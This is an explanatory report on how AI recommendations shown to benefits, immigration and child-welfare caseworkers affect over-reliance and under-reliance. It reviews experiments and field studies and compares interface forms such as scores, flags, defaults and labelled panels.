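# Showing AI recommendations to caseworkers: interface designs and their effect on over-reliance

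## What do caseworkers see, and what is automation bias?

Caseworkers, such as benefits officers, child-welfare screeners and immigration officials, assess individual cases and decide or advise on them. They work in case-management software, which holds each case's records, tasks, decisions and letters. Agencies increasingly use this software to show them recommendations as well. A recommendation here means any output that points towards a decision, from a single number to a paragraph of prose. The caseworker still decides, but the value of having her do so depends on whether she notices when the recommendation is wrong and uses it when it is right.

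### One case, from intake to appeal

Take an invented applicant. Her employer cuts her shifts, her partner moves out, and she asks her city for income support.

At intake, the software reads the applicant's form and bank statements and may raise a flag to mark something that needs attention. Here it flags possible undeclared income, because three transfers of the same amount came from the same account. At triage, the agency decides who will look at the file and how soon. A model can help by giving each case a score, such as a risk of 7 out of 10, or by sorting cases into bands. The Home Office, the UK interior ministry, used to band visa applications with a "streaming" tool. According to EIN, a British immigration-law information service, the tool rated each application red, amber or green based on nationality and other factors. A model may also just set the applicant's place in the queue.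 That output is the easiest to miss, because a caseworker who opens the first file in the queue may not feel that anything has advised her.

Assessment is the stage where someone works out whether the applicant qualifies. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues describe a Dutch city whose caseworkers do this with the help of Avola, a business rule engine (software that applies written rules to the facts of a case). The caseworker still makes the final decision on eligibility. She might also ask a language model assistant a question, such as whether a loan from a relative counts as income, and get a suggested answer.

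When a caseworker has to make a decision, the software can propose an action, such as granting, refusing or asking for more papers. The Home Office has such a system for immigration cases, called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases). According to the department's own account, which the UK's information-rights regulator, the ICO, published in a decision notice of November 2024, IPIC recommends a possible next immigration action and returns its results in priority order. A member of staff then accepts or rejects each recommendation, and the Home Office sets no targets for either.

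A language model can then draft the letter to the applicant, including the reasons for the decision. If the applicant appeals, a second officer sees the flag, the score and the first officer's note in the file, perhaps under a machine-written summary. The second officer may then take a mistake made at intake for an established fact.

### Fixed rules and trained models

A caseworker may not be able to tell from the screen what kind of system produced a recommendation. A fixed-rule system follows conditions that people wrote down, while a machine-learning model estimates an answer from patterns in past cases. Either can show a red band or a proposed refusal, with the same two buttons underneath.

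Avola is a rule system that implements the written law on welfare eligibility, and legal experts validate the coded version. The Home Office says in the ICO notice that IPIC also applies business rules and "is not trained". EIN describes IPIC as complex algorithmic analysis of multiple data streams, and as far more opaque than the old traffic lights. Both descriptions may be fair, but an officer could not judge them by looking at an IPIC recommendation.

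The difference between rule engines and trained models matters more for their errors. If someone encodes a rule without one of its exceptions, the engine will get every case under that exception wrong in the same way. A trained model's mistakes are harder to predict from the statute book, but it can usually attach a probability to its output, which a rule engine ordinarily can't.

Over-reliance is a problem for rule engines as well as trained models. A rule engine's output looks like the law itself, which gives a busy officer a reason not to check it. de Troya and colleagues mapped Avola's hazards with eight people from the municipality, civil society organisations and ombudsmen's offices. The hazards included denial of benefits and people's inability to contest wrongful decisions. The list comes from a small group and doesn't measure how often these problems occur.

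### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the evidence warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, a caseworker refuses the claim because the software flagged it, even though the bank statements show that the three transfers were a loan from the applicant's sister. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the system did not flag it. For example, a caseworker approves an unflagged claim without noticing that the tenancy agreement in the file ran out a year ago.

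According to the clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, first described automation bias in aviation, and others later documented it in clinical decision support, the software that advises clinicians. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review focused on healthcare, found that most studies showed better overall performance with decision support, but that people often failed to recognise the new errors it can introduce.

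Researchers had mostly treated automation bias separately from complacency, which means monitoring a system too little. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for their attention. A caseworker who answers calls while handling dozens of open files works under similar conditions, although the review was not about casework.

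They also found that experts showed both complacency and automation bias, as novices did. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. If the same holds for caseworkers, a training day will not be enough, and the agency will also have to look at the software.

Experience may still help somewhat, judging from a study of clinicians that *Augmentation or erosion?* treats as the clearest experimental estimate. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the share that very experienced readers rated correctly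 from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated, and an error in 30% of the later cases is a harsh test, so the percentages do not carry over to a clinic, let alone a benefits office.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to produce, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability for the result. They cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. Annotation is very different from deciding a benefits claim, but the result may still be relevant because software designers directly control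 how much effort a correction takes. Bengio and colleagues also warn that researchers have little long-term evidence and limited access to data on how people use these systems in practice.

### Reliance is something people do

An agency can observe what its staff do with recommendations, but it cannot observe a bias directly. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats over-reliance as behaviour, distinct from feelings about the system. Over-reliance means following an incorrect recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring a correct one. Appropriate reliance means following correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

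Trusting a tool is different from relying on it. A caseworker may distrust a tool and still accept its output, to save time or because agreeing feels safer than defending a different decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on reliance and argues that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. A survey in which all staff report confidence in a new system is therefore weak evidence of how many of its mistakes they catch.

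Under-reliance attracts less concern, but it also harms people. Ibrahim and colleagues find it when people overestimate their own abilities, have seen the machine err, or were already uneasy about automation. If a caseworker ignores a correct suggestion that an applicant qualifies for a supplement, the applicant loses money, just as she would after a false flag.

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers. This is a weakness of the literature, so evidence from working caseworkers deserves more weight where it exists.

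### A worked example: 100 cases

Suppose a caseworker handles 100 cases, and someone later establishes the right answer to each. In each case, she records her own answer, sees the system's, and can then change hers.

| Who is right at first | Cases | She switches to the system's answer | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | Nothing to switch | 60 |
| Only the system | 20 | 15 | 15 |
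| Only the caseworker | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Neither | 10 | Switching gains nothing | 0 |
| All cases | 100 | | 79 |

The caseworker gets 79% of her cases right, compared with 70% if she had worked alone and 80% for the system alone. With perfect discernment, meaning she sided with whichever was right every time they differed, she would have reached 90%. That is the most she could achieve by choosing between the two answers, because both are wrong in the other 10% of cases.

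Her over-reliance rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%: of the cases that she had right and the system had wrong, she gave up her own answer in six. Her under-reliance rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%. Write O for the first rate and U for the second, both as fractions, and her final accuracy in per cent is

60 + 20 × (1 − U) + 10 × (1 − O).

Accepting everything (U = 0, O = 1) gives the system's 80%, and ignoring everything gives her own 70%.

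The system looks like a success to a manager because it brought a nine-point improvement over the unaided caseworker, although the caseworker and the system together did slightly worse than the system alone. Goddard and colleagues described this pattern, in which overall performance improves but new errors appear.

Now suppose the agency adds a stern warning to the screen and over-reliance halves, to 30%. That saves three cases. If the warning also makes her wary of good advice, so that under-reliance rises to 50%, she loses five, and her accuracy drops to 77%. General suspicion is a poor substitute for discernment, at least when the system is right in twice as many of the disagreements as she is. (With a worse system the sum could come out the other way. The sum also counts a wrongful refusal and a wrongful payment as equally bad, which few applicants would accept.)

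Both rates use only cases in which either the person or the AI was right and the other was wrong. This is because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, nobody can infer reliance when a person's first answer already matches the AI's advice, since the person may have followed the AI or thought the same thing independently.

Other researchers use what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, in which any wrong final answer after wrong advice is over-reliance, whatever the person thought beforehand. Counted this way, the same decisions give the caseworker an over-reliance of 80%, because she ends up wrong in 16 of the 20 cases where the system is wrong. Her under-reliance becomes about 6%, because she ends up wrong in 5 of the 80 cases where the system is right. Ten of the 22 experiments used the traditional count, ten used a newer one that looks at whether people switch when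 they disagree with the AI, and two used a third approach. An over-reliance figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers divided by.

The example also assumes that the caseworker forms a first answer, but a caseworker who sees the recommendation from the start may never form one. It misses omissions at triage, because a file left unopened at the bottom of the queue is not among the hundred cases. The arithmetic also treats every recommendation as either right or wrong, and a drafted letter with one false sentence is neither. Ibrahim and colleagues raise this difficulty about language-model output in general.

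Within those limits, a designer aims to reduce both O and U, preferably together. Attempts so far have had mixed results. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, seven studies reported a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five a negative effect and six no clear effect. Designers can choose the form of the recommendation, its timing (before or after the caseworker reaches her own view), the confidence stated with it, the reasons given for it, and the controls for accepting or rejecting it.

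## How far do caseworkers follow recommendations, right and wrong?

Caseworkers often follow wrong recommendations and often don't follow right ones, though how often depends on the setting. When benefits advisers worked alone with a chatbot's answer beside each question, they agreed with a poor chatbot about as often as with a good one. Child-protection teams in one Colorado county rarely changed a decision because of a risk score. In a larger trial, children came to less harm when teams could consult a risk score.

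### An experiment with 125 caseworkers

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in California, with about four years of experience on average. They advise clients and help them apply for SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, and many other programmes, but do not decide claims.

Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. One question asked whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which is allowed only for clients who are over 60 or have a disability. The researchers made the questions difficult on purpose by basing them on mistakes that government agencies commonly make, and two quality-control experts confirmed the correct answer to each.

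A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's answer to each one. The chatbot was simulated, but it was inspired by a real one that the company Nava had piloted with caseworkers. The researchers collected answers from language models and picked the most helpful correct answer to each question and, where they had one, the most plausible wrong answer. This let them set how many wrong answers each caseworker saw, from none to 21, for ten levels of chatbot accuracy between 100% and 53%.

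The control group got 49% of the questions right, where guessing would have given 20–25%. Caseworkers with suggestions got 70% right on average, and the gain depended on the chatbot:

| Chatbot accuracy | Caseworkers | Their accuracy | Gain over control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% | |
| Low (53–73%) | 26 | 57% | 8 points |
| Medium (80–93%) | 17 | 73% | 24 points |
| High (96–100%) | 51 | 76% | 27 points |

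The suggestions did not save time. The median question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without.

These averages mix the effects of right and wrong suggestions. To separate them, Gosciak and colleagues looked at the 35 questions that some caseworkers had seen with a wrong suggestion, and sorted them by how well the control group had done. The last column below is calculated from their published averages and does not appear in the paper.

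| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Share of suggestions that must be right to beat no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions. The control group answered three-quarters of these correctly, but caseworkers shown a wrong suggestion answered fewer than a third correctly. On hard questions, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by only nine points, because most caseworkers would have got the question wrong anyway. Right suggestions helped more on hard questions, raising accuracy by 45 points, compared with only ten on easy ones.

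Caseworkers did not record an answer before they saw the chatbot's suggestion, so nobody can count how many switched. A comparison between groups implies that, on easy questions, about six in ten of the right answers were lost when the suggestion was wrong (the paper describes this as roughly two-thirds). Each question had four or five options, so some of the wrong final answers may have differed from the chatbot's wrong answer.

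In four of the experiment's questions, the right answer depended on a particular combination of the client's circumstances, such as age and disability. Accuracy on these was about 33% without help and 7% with a wrong suggestion. Four questions are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they resemble ordinary casework more closely than the others. A chatbot can give an answer that is correct for most clients but wrong for the current one, and the caseworker has to notice the error.

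### Telling a good chatbot from a bad one

After the test, caseworkers estimated how many of the chatbot's suggestions had been correct. Their estimates were almost unrelated to the actual number, with a correlation of 0.04 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Caseworkers whose chatbot had made 21 mistakes were about as likely to give a high estimate as those whose chatbot had made none.

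Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in how often caseworkers agreed with good and bad chatbots. Caseworkers' past agreement better predicted whether they would accept the next suggestion, with each additional percentage point raising the likelihood by 0.7 points. Years of experience made little difference to caseworkers' accuracy, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that expertise does not protect people from automation bias.

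The 0.04 may not be a fixed limit on what caseworkers can notice. More than half of those with a chatbot had one that made at most two mistakes, so they had little to detect. The published design also includes no step that told caseworkers whether an answer was right, whereas in an office a supervisor or an angry client might eventually tell them.

### How often must the help be right?

The last column of the table above answers a question that an agency should ask before it buys a chatbot: how accurate must the suggestions be for caseworkers to do better with them than without them? Let C be the percentage of questions that caseworkers get right unaided, R the percentage after a right suggestion and W the percentage after a wrong one. If a fraction p of the suggestions is right, caseworkers' accuracy with the chatbot is

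p × R + (1 − p) × W.

This is higher than C when

p > (C − W) / (R − W).

For easy questions, the threshold is (75 − 29.7) / (85.4 − 29.7) = 45.3 / 55.7, or about 81%. For hard questions, it is (22.4 − 13.2) / (67.7 − 13.2) = 9.2 / 54.5, or about 17%.

A chatbot that is right half the time would raise caseworkers' accuracy on hard questions from 22% to about 40%, while one that is right three-quarters of the time would slightly lower their accuracy on easy questions, from 75% to about 71%. Nava's real chatbot answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly, but its effect would depend on which questions it got wrong, and a vendor's average accuracy figure doesn't show that. If its mistakes fell mostly on hard questions, caseworkers would gain nearly everywhere.

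The calculation assumes that R and W stay the same whatever the chatbot's overall accuracy, which is plausible because caseworkers did not adjust their agreement to its quality. It also assumes that the wrong suggestions are as convincing as those in the experiment. The researchers chose the most plausible ones, so a higher error rate could be acceptable if a chatbot's mistakes were more obvious. Finally, the calculation counts every mistake equally, as in the earlier example of 100 cases.

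The easy threshold is less reliable than the hard one because it comes from only four questions. The researchers also used the control group's answers both to label questions as easy or hard and to measure unaided accuracy. Some questions will have counted as easy partly because the few people who answered them happened to do well. That would make the unaided score and the threshold too high for easy questions, and the threshold too low for hard ones. But excluding caseworkers who failed an attention check hardly changes the thresholds, which become 86% for easy questions and 16% for hard ones.

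To show suggestions only on hard questions, an agency would have to know in advance which questions are hard. The quality-control experts labelled every question by difficulty before the experiment, and about half of their labels did not match how caseworkers performed.

### The plateau

Caseworkers began to score lower than the chatbot once it was right about 80% of the time, and the gap was wide above 90%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". It was clearest on hard questions, where caseworkers scored 65% with a chatbot that was always right. Copying its answers would have earned them 100%.

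It is less certain whether caseworkers' accuracy levels off or only rises more slowly as chatbots become more accurate. Weighted by how many caseworkers saw each one, the chatbots in the low, medium and high groups averaged 63%, 87% and 98% accuracy. For each extra point of chatbot accuracy, caseworkers' accuracy was higher by about 0.7 points between the low and medium groups, and by about 0.3 points between the medium and high groups. The medium group had only 17 people, so a few unusual individuals could have skewed these figures. In all three groups, caseworkers were less accurate on average than the chatbot they used.

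The researchers attribute the plateau to a lack of trust. Caseworkers did underestimate their chatbots, though not by much. They thought 76% of the suggestions were correct, when the true average was about 86%, and they reported using 70%. Someone who can't tell which suggestions are wrong, but believes three in four are right, would do best to accept every suggestion on questions where she has only a hunch. Low trust therefore explains only part of the unused advice, and some of it probably comes from caseworkers acting on hunches they should have dropped.

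Gosciak and colleagues consider caseworkers' failure to use correct suggestions a much larger problem than the harm from incorrect ones, given how accurate chatbots may become. This holds for the average question in their study, but less well for an agency whose staff mostly answer easy questions, where correct suggestions help little and incorrect ones do a lot of damage.

The experiment also differed from office work in ways that probably made the chatbot look better. Caseworkers did not have to write the prompts or interpret a rambling reply. Nava's chatbot scored only 76% when the researchers asked it the same questions in open-ended form. The researchers also asked participants not to use Google or other outside tools, so they could not check answers as they usually would. About 37% of participants failed the attention check, a tricky instruction halfway through. The researchers kept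 them in the main results because real caseworkers are distracted too, and the results without them were similar.

### Risk scores in child protection

Child-protection workers in several US counties see a different kind of recommendation, which helps them decide whether to investigate a family or close the report. The reports often come from teachers or nurses with a concern about a child, and the agency can't investigate them all. In the counties described below, a model scores the chance that the child will be removed from home within two years, on a scale from 1 to 20. The model uses past records and ignores the new allegation.

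Researchers have to judge a score like this by what happened across many cases, because the outcome of one case can't show whether the score was right. In Douglas County, Colorado, only 35% of children with the highest possible score were later removed from home.

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681. For a random set of reported families, teams of about five social workers could consult the score while deciding whether to investigate. They consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions. Children in this group later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

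Investigations increased among children who were in fact coming to harm and fell among healthier ones, but they did not increase among children with high scores, so the gains did not come from obeying the score. Grimon and Mills analysed the notes that teams wrote during their discussions and found more attention to family structure and to recent changes in a family's circumstances. Their explanation is that workers who saw the score had less digging to do in old records, so they could think about how the new allegation fitted the family's history. The gains were largest in complicated cases, including those in which the workers had said they were unsure.

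This is the best evidence that caseworkers can use recommendations with good judgment, because hospital records are independent of the agency's decisions. But it doesn't measure how often caseworkers over-rely on recommendations. The researchers randomised access to the score, not its correctness, so the trial can't show what teams did when the score was badly wrong. The claim that the teams also outperformed the algorithm alone comes from statistical estimates, because letting an algorithm decide alone was neither legal nor practical.

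For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed 41 meetings in Douglas County in which teams reviewed 207 reports. Only some of the teams had access to the risk score, and they looked at it after discussing the report and reaching a first view.

The researchers found two cases in which a score changed the decision, both times towards more scrutiny of the family. In one, a team had meant to close a report of physical abuse, saw a score of 16 and reconsidered how unclear the evidence was. In the other, a score of 20 made a worker uneasy about closing a report of sexual abuse, and the team passed the new concerns to colleagues already dealing with the child.

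Otherwise the workers explained the disagreement away by saying that the model lacked context, or that it gave too much weight to old history or to particular risk factors such as a parent's drinking. Some objections were sound. The model ignored the current report, so its score could not reflect a new injury. Others were guesses. Several workers assumed that parents' criminal records raised the score, but the model did not use them.

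Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question a score that matched the team's view. A low score that supported a mistaken decision to close a case would therefore go unquestioned in such a meeting, and it might make the team more confident in the decision. Scores in the middle of the scale had little influence, and one worker called them "useless".

The researchers also found no statistically significant association between scores and decisions. With so few cases the estimate is imprecise, and the odds of an investigation could still have roughly tripled between the bottom of the scale and the top. The transcripts are stronger evidence than the regression, but they come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and from people who knew they were on camera.

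A third study, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), covers a large county in the western United States where the case-management software could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. It reports that access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk families and had no effect on investigations of higher-risk ones. The effect faded over time, even though workers opened the tool more often. They may have learned from the scores or stopped giving them weight.

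The evidence from this apparent natural experiment, created by an accident of software, is weaker than the study's abstract suggests. The abstract describes a comparison of mornings and afternoons before and after the tool arrived, but according to the limitations section, unreliable timestamps made that comparison impossible. The study relies mainly on a comparison after the tool arrived, when morning teams chose to investigate in 48% of cases and afternoon teams in 37%. The two groups also saw somewhat different kinds of reports. The findings are plausible, but they are weak evidence on their own.

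Haim and Vaithianathan also argue that a policy based on the score would have predicted removals better than the workers' decisions did. That seems to contradict Grimon and Mills, who think workers with the score do better than the score alone, but the two pairs of researchers measured different outcomes. Haim and Vaithianathan used removals, which the model was built to predict, so it had an advantage. Grimon and Mills used injuries that bring a child to hospital, which are closer to what the agency is trying to prevent.

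### When the score itself was miscalculated

The oldest and best-known of these tools is in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers who screen hotline calls have seen a risk score since 2016. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines decisions made while a technical fault caused the system to display some scores incorrectly. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

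That makes the fault a rare field test of over-reliance. The workers did not know about it, but they could check the score against the caller's account and the family's records, which would not have matched a score that was far too low or too high. The result shows that people can notice a faulty score in real work. It is less informative about errors that the case file gives no reason to suspect, such as those of a model that has learned a biased pattern from the same records the worker reads.

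Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues studied that kind of error in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) and found that the workers' decisions produced a smaller gap between Black and white children than the algorithm alone would have. Another study of Allegheny, summarised by Haim and Vaithianathan, found that introducing the tool reduced racial disparities. Both findings can be true, because the first study compares the workers with the algorithm alone and the second compares the county before and after it introduced the tool.

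Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed Allegheny's workers for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. Workers drew on knowledge of the case that the model lacked and on their beliefs about what the model could do. They also felt pressure from the organisation about how often they disagreed with the model. An agency's override figures may therefore partly reflect how comfortable its staff are disagreeing openly.

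### How independent are these studies?

The child-protection studies overlap, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of separate studies would. The three named Allegheny studies concern one county and one tool, and the last two are by largely the same research team. The Douglas County transcripts come from a randomised trial by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, so they help explain that trial but do not independently confirm it. According to Eiermann and colleagues, workers in the trial who could see scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases.

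Grimon and Mills do not name the agency they studied, which was different from the one in the Douglas County trial. Haim and Vaithianathan do not name theirs either, but they call the two settings similar, and the two papers describe how the developers trained the models in nearly the same words. However, one paper describes teams of about five that met in the mornings, and the other describes smaller teams that met twice a day. The studies could cover one county at different times or two counties in one state, so counting them as separate confirmations would be unwise.

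The tools are also related. Rhema Vaithianathan and her colleagues developed the tool used in the hospital-admissions trial, and Grimon and Mills describe the Allegheny and Douglas County tools as previous versions of it. Vaithianathan also co-wrote the study of morning and afternoon meetings. So the field evidence mostly concerns one family of risk scores, and part of it comes from people with a stake in the tools. The food-benefit experiment shares no county agency or dataset with the field studies.

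### Following the advice that fits

People may also follow recommendations selectively, when the advice matches a stereotype about the person concerned. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call this selective adherence in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. An official who already suspects a certain group of fraud might accept a flag against one of its members but question the same flag against someone else. The overall rate of agreement could look acceptable even if the mistakes fell on one group.

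In Dutch experiments, participants did not defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert who gave the same advice. They did follow advice from either source more readily when it fitted a stereotype, a pattern called selective adherence. This pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment with civil servants. However, they ran that experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, so the officials may have been unusually alert. Selective adherence among officials therefore remains a reasonable concern, although this experiment did not confirm it.

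Something similar but milder happened in the Douglas County meetings, where workers examined only the scores that contradicted their own judgment. As far as the transcripts show, stereotypes played no part in this, but the effect is similar because a recommendation that agrees with a caseworker's mistake gets no scrutiny.

### Why some caseworkers defer and others don't

Much of the difference depends on what the caseworker knows that the system doesn't. A child-protection team has the new allegation, which is not part of the model's input, so when the allegation and the model's output conflict, the team has something specific to check. The advisers in the food-benefit experiment had a short card about the client, a question and a confidently worded answer, with no policy manual or colleague to consult.

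Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern when they pooled experiments from many fields in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, but the combination tended to do better than either alone when people working alone outperformed the AI. In the food-benefit experiment, most of the chatbots outperformed caseworkers working alone, and caseworkers using them did worse than the chatbots alone. Grimon and Mills see their result as consistent with the meta-analysis, because their workers had information of their own and understood what went into the score.

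Difficulty also explains some of this behavior, but not all of it. On a hard question, a caseworker has little knowledge to check a suggestion against, so following it is often sensible. But caseworkers also followed wrong suggestions on easy questions, which the control group mostly answered correctly. Gosciak and colleagues suspect that people who could have answered correctly weren't confident enough to overrule the chatbot. If so, better training in the rules would help only where it also made caseworkers more confident in what they know.

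Feedback explains less of the difference between the two groups than one might expect. The advisers apparently received none, but child-protection workers don't get much either. A team may never hear of a family again after closing a report, and the outcome the model predicts can take two years to occur. The teams did, however, repeatedly see scores on cases they understood. In Douglas County, they made a game of guessing the score before looking at it. This gave them a sense of how the tool scored cases, but some of what they learned was wrong.

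Team discussion is a more promising explanation. A worker accepting or dismissing a score in front of colleagues may have to give a reason. Grimon and Mills found that the tool improved equity more in larger teams, and Haim and Vaithianathan think that group meetings reduce the risk of automation bias. Neither study randomly assigned people to work alone or together, so the effect of discussion remains a conjecture. The Douglas County transcripts also show that a group can easily persuade itself to dismiss a warning.

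How often staff follow a score may also depend on what happens when they disagree with it. In the hospital-admissions trial, consulting the score was voluntary and the teams kept full control of the decision. But one team in Douglas County worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision to close a case "because of the score". Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could investigate every high-risk report by default unless the team gives reasons not to. Such a rule would probably make staff follow the score more often, including when they shouldn't.

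Some of the apparent discernment may also reflect what researchers can measure. They can easily tell when an adviser accepts a wrong answer about food benefits, but not whether a Douglas County team that keeps its decision despite a score of 19 is perceptive or stubborn, because the transcripts don't record what happened to the child. Of the child-protection studies, only the hospital-admissions trial combines randomly assigned access to a score with an independent measure of harm. Its teams had five members, a separate source of information and permission to disagree. A benefits officer working alone with a chatbot and a queue has none of these by default, and her position is closer to that of the 94 advisers.

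## In what form should the recommendation appear, and who should see it?

A risk model produces a number, such as 0.31, and someone at the agency or its supplier decides how much of it the caseworker will see. Agencies have turned such numbers into scores, colours, queues and pre-ticked boxes. The information each form leaves out affects which mistakes the caseworker is likely to make.

### One estimate in seven forms

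Take again the invented applicant whose bank statements show three equal transfers, and suppose a model puts the chance that she has undeclared income at 31%. That estimate could reach the caseworker in any of these forms:

| Form | What the caseworker sees | What it leaves out | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric score | "7 out of 10" | What a 7 means and which facts produced it | Reading a rank as a probability |
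| Coloured band | An amber marker | How close the case is to green or red | Treating everyone in the band alike |
| Flag | "Possible undeclared income" | How strong the suspicion is, and what the software never checked | Approving unflagged claims without reading them |
| Ranked queue | The applicant's file, third from the top | The fact that a model chose the order | Missing a problem in a file further down |
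| Preselected default | A form with "request more papers" already ticked | The case for the other options | Accepting the choice by doing nothing |
| Proposed action | "Suggested: request more papers", with buttons to accept or reject | Options that the system did not propose | Weighing one option instead of all of them |
| Panel beside the record | A side panel with the estimate and some detail | Little, if she opens it | Ignoring the panel, or reading it in place of the file |

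Bands group scores using cut-offs. If amber starts at 30%, an applicant at 30% is amber and one at 29% is green, although their scores are nearly the same. An applicant at 59%, with a much higher score, may also be amber. Bands do give the agency a consistent rule for how much checking each case receives. A number keeps the finer differences, but caseworkers may not use them. In Douglas County, scores in the middle of the scale had little influence on the teams.

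The main weakness of flags is that they make errors of omission more likely. A caseworker might, for example, overlook an expired tenancy agreement because the claim wasn't flagged. Software could reduce this risk by listing the checks it ran and the ones it didn't.

The harm a wrong flag does depends on the action that follows it. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a model that identifies child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down, so caseworkers can step in early. DWP estimates that the project keeps an extra 715 cases a month out of arrears. A wrong flag there probably leads to an unnecessary phone call to a parent, whereas a wrong flag for undeclared income can delay money someone needs for rent.

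Proposed actions and preselected defaults both name an outcome, but a proposed action takes effect only if the caseworker accepts it, while a default goes through unless she changes it. In an annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, people corrected fewer errors when correction took extra effort, which suggests that defaults carry more risk of over-reliance. If the caseworker has to open a panel to see the recommendation, she may not look at it at all, though the teams in Grimon and Mills's trial usually did consult an optional score.

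None of the caseworker trials described so far compared a number with a colour, or a flag with a default. Most of the errors in the table are therefore predicted from how each form works, so an agency choosing between two forms would have to test them on its own staff.

### Telling the caseworker what she is looking at

Whatever the form, the caseworker needs to know that a system produced the output, what the output was for, how recent the data is, and what the system could not take into account. For the invented applicant, a useful notice might read: "Possible undeclared income. A model estimated this from bank statements up to 3 March. Nobody has confirmed it. The model cannot distinguish a loan from wages."

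The notice should also appear apart from verified facts. If "undeclared income" is in the same list as the applicant's date of birth and address, it looks like something the agency has verified. The notice's label should stay with it when someone copies it into a note. Otherwise, the officer who hears the appeal may mistake it for the finding of the colleague who wrote the note.

A February 2019 version of Allegheny County's child-protection screen showed the model's version, the date and time of the last run, an explanation of what the score predicted, and a warning not to use the score in investigations. The text mentioned "hundreds of data elements" but not that the model did not use the new allegation.

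Those notices did not give workers a good understanding of the tool. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledges in a 2024 review of research, citing Kawakami and colleagues, that despite training, call screeners did not know which data went into the score or how the model weighted it. Some reran the tool with slightly different data to work out what changed the score.

Technology companies have published general advice on presenting AI to users. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi and colleagues, 2019) starts with making clear what a system can do and how well it can do it. Google's *People + AI Guidebook* advises designers to help people judge when to trust a system, partly by telling them what data it uses. IBM's Carbon, a library of ready-made interface parts, includes a small "AI" label that users can click for an explanation. When someone overwrites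 a value that the AI filled in, Carbon can replace the label with a button that restores the AI's value. A benefits agency should be cautious about using that button, because it makes cancelling an override easier than making one.

Little of this advice is backed by evidence on over-reliance. Microsoft's team had 49 design practitioners apply its guidelines to 20 existing products, which tested whether designers could understand and use the guidelines, but not whether the people using those products caught more mistakes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's Dutch experiments suggest that knowing advice comes from a machine may not make people much more or less careful with it. Labelling the advice is still worthwhile, because caseworkers can't check a system's limits unless they know a system was involved.

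Commercial products follow the guides only in part. Microsoft's documentation for Dynamics 365 Customer Service shows an assistant in a pane beside the case record, with a notice that AI-generated content may be incorrect. The notice identifies the source, but it appears with right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. Salesforce's Einstein Case Classification predicts the values of fields in a case. According to the company's documentation, an administrator can set the software to show its suggestions, preselect the best one, or save it without a caseworker's review. The same prediction can appear to a caseworker as a suggestion, a default or an established fact, depending on a setting she may never see.

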